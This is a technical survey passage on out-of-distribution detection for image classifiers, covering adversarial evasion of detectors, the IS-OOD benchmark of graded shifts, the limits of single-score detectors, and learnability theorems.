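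An attacker who knows about the detector can also optimize against it. Guille-Escuret and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner, who defeated ten published detectors by adding the detector to the attack's objective. Such an attacker can evade a zoo that uses the BH rule by raising every network's p-value above $\alpha$. Each additional network makes this harder, but attacks often transfer between networks, so the difficulty may grow slowly. BROAD does not measure how hard such attacks are, so its results for attacks do not guarantee security.

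BROAD is also limited to images, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues name text and audio as areas for future work. The ZODE and DSDE results come from image classifiers too. The gains from combining models may be larger or smaller where the available networks differ in other ways.

### How new does a class have to be?

Benchmarks treat OOD as a yes-or-no property, although some new classes are much closer to the ID classes than others. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare this to the old puzzle of how many grains can leave a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, measures the degree of shift instead:

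1. A rotation of CLIP's feature space, learned from text, splits each image's feature vector into a semantic half (what the image shows) and a covariate half (its style and quality).
2. For each half, the distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image gives the degree of shift.
3. Eight levels of each kind of shift divide ImageNet-21K into 64 groups.

With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of most scores rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest to the highest level of semantic shift. KNN improved by 6.64 points per level and MSP by 5.59, but GradNorm improved by only 1.27 and RankFeat by 0.79, so these two seem to depend on something other than the content of the image. That may be why GradNorm, although weak alone, was in the best set of four scores that Dadalto and colleagues found on the same architecture.

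Stronger shifts in style made most scores slightly worse at detecting new classes in ImageNet-21K. On a second set of generated images with more extreme styles, such as paper cutouts, many scores improved as the style became stranger. A detector can do well on such images by responding to the style rather than the class.

The low AUROCs at the first semantic level warrant the same caution as the SSB-hard results. Long and colleagues note that some ImageNet-21K labels nearly duplicate ID classes, such as "African bush elephant" and "African elephant", so a detector is right to accept these images as ID. CLIP also defines the scale of semantic levels, so it might favor a detector built on CLIP.

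IS-OOD tests single scores. Xia and Bouganis's results suggest that averaging multiplies the separation the members already have. If so, an ensemble should gain most at the middle levels, because the lowest levels have little separation to multiply and the highest have few errors left to correct.

### Inputs with the same scores

A detector that computes one score per input cannot separate inputs with identical scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) formalizes this limit. If different inputs can share a score, at least two other distributions, different from the in-distribution (ID) one and from each other, have exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID data. A test based on the score therefore flags inputs from all three equally often.

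The proof shifts probability between inputs that share a score. Suppose images a and b both score 1, images c and d both score 2, and all four are equally common in the ID data. A distribution that produces a and c more often than b and d can have the same distribution of scores. The argument also works for seven scores from seven networks, as long as different images can share all seven. Such overlap is hard to avoid because a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

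The result matters less for OOD detection than it sounds, because the alternative distributions in the proof contain only inputs that the ID distribution could also produce, in different proportions. A detector that accepts them makes no mistake by the usual definition. It matters more in practice that a single score carries little information about the kind of shift. On CIFAR-10, Jaziri and colleagues found that detectors separated ID from OOD images well, but the scores of different kinds of OOD images overlapped heavily. Their method keeps many statistics from the steps of a diffusion model instead of merging them. A zoo's separate p-values might also help distinguish kinds of shift if the engineer stores them.

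### When is OOD detection learnable?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked more broadly whether a learning algorithm that sees only ID data can, given enough data, get arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in some collection. They are a different group from the one that compared random seeds.

They found a condition that must hold for each pair. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the average losses of detector $h$ on ID and OOD inputs, and let $w$ be the share of OOD inputs. Then for every $w$ below 1,

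$$\inf_h \big[(1-w)R_{\text{in}}(h) + w R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-w)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + w \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

This condition requires that a detector can do as well as possible on ID and OOD inputs at the same time. It fails if the two distributions overlap. With a single ID class, the right side is zero, because accepting every input gives no ID errors and flagging every input gives no OOD errors. But if some inputs can come from either distribution, every detector makes errors on them, so the left side is above zero. The best decision for these inputs depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can't be determined from ID data.

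Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang, Li and colleagues prove this for any collection of detectors that meets three conditions:

- For every input, at least one detector in the collection flags it.
- The collection has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is finite for ordinary neural networks.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.

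A finite sample leaves gaps, and OOD inputs could lie in any of them. When in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap, fully connected networks, and detectors that use MSP or energy on them, can learn OOD detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for a training set to cover. A longer version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so choosing a better threshold does not avoid them.

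Adding detectors doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems. Seven networks combined by a BH rule still form one function that accepts or flags each input, and the theorems cover every such function. Combining a fixed number of networks by a fixed rule also leaves the VC dimension finite. Pre-training on other data can help with OOD inputs that resemble that data, but the theorems require success on every pair of distributions in the collection, including those where pre-training doesn't help.

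### The case for a limited range of shifts

A deployed detector does not have to succeed on every conceivable distribution. A fruit-sorting camera will encounter leaves, stones and dirty lenses, but it does not need to recognize an adversarially chosen gap in its training data. A theoretical result from Fang, Li and colleagues supports this point. They show that if there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single detector comes close to the best result on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

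Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even in the weaker sense where the required amount of data can depend on the distribution. Detection does become learnable in this sense if every OOD input lies more than some distance $\tau$ from all possible ID inputs. If the ID inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the same sample size is enough for every distribution.

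In this case, a simple detector accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly flags fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. This rule is essentially the KNN score with $k=1$ and a fixed threshold, which gives some theoretical support for using distances on far-OOD data.

The reply is weakest for near-OOD inputs. If fur seals lie close to sea lions in feature space, $\tau$ is tiny, and the training set must cover the ID region densely. If the features vary in $d$ directions, halving $\tau$ can multiply the number of training examples needed by $2^d$, about a million for $d=20$. Adding a network can help without adding ID examples if its features place the two animals further apart, because the same training set is then dense enough to separate them.
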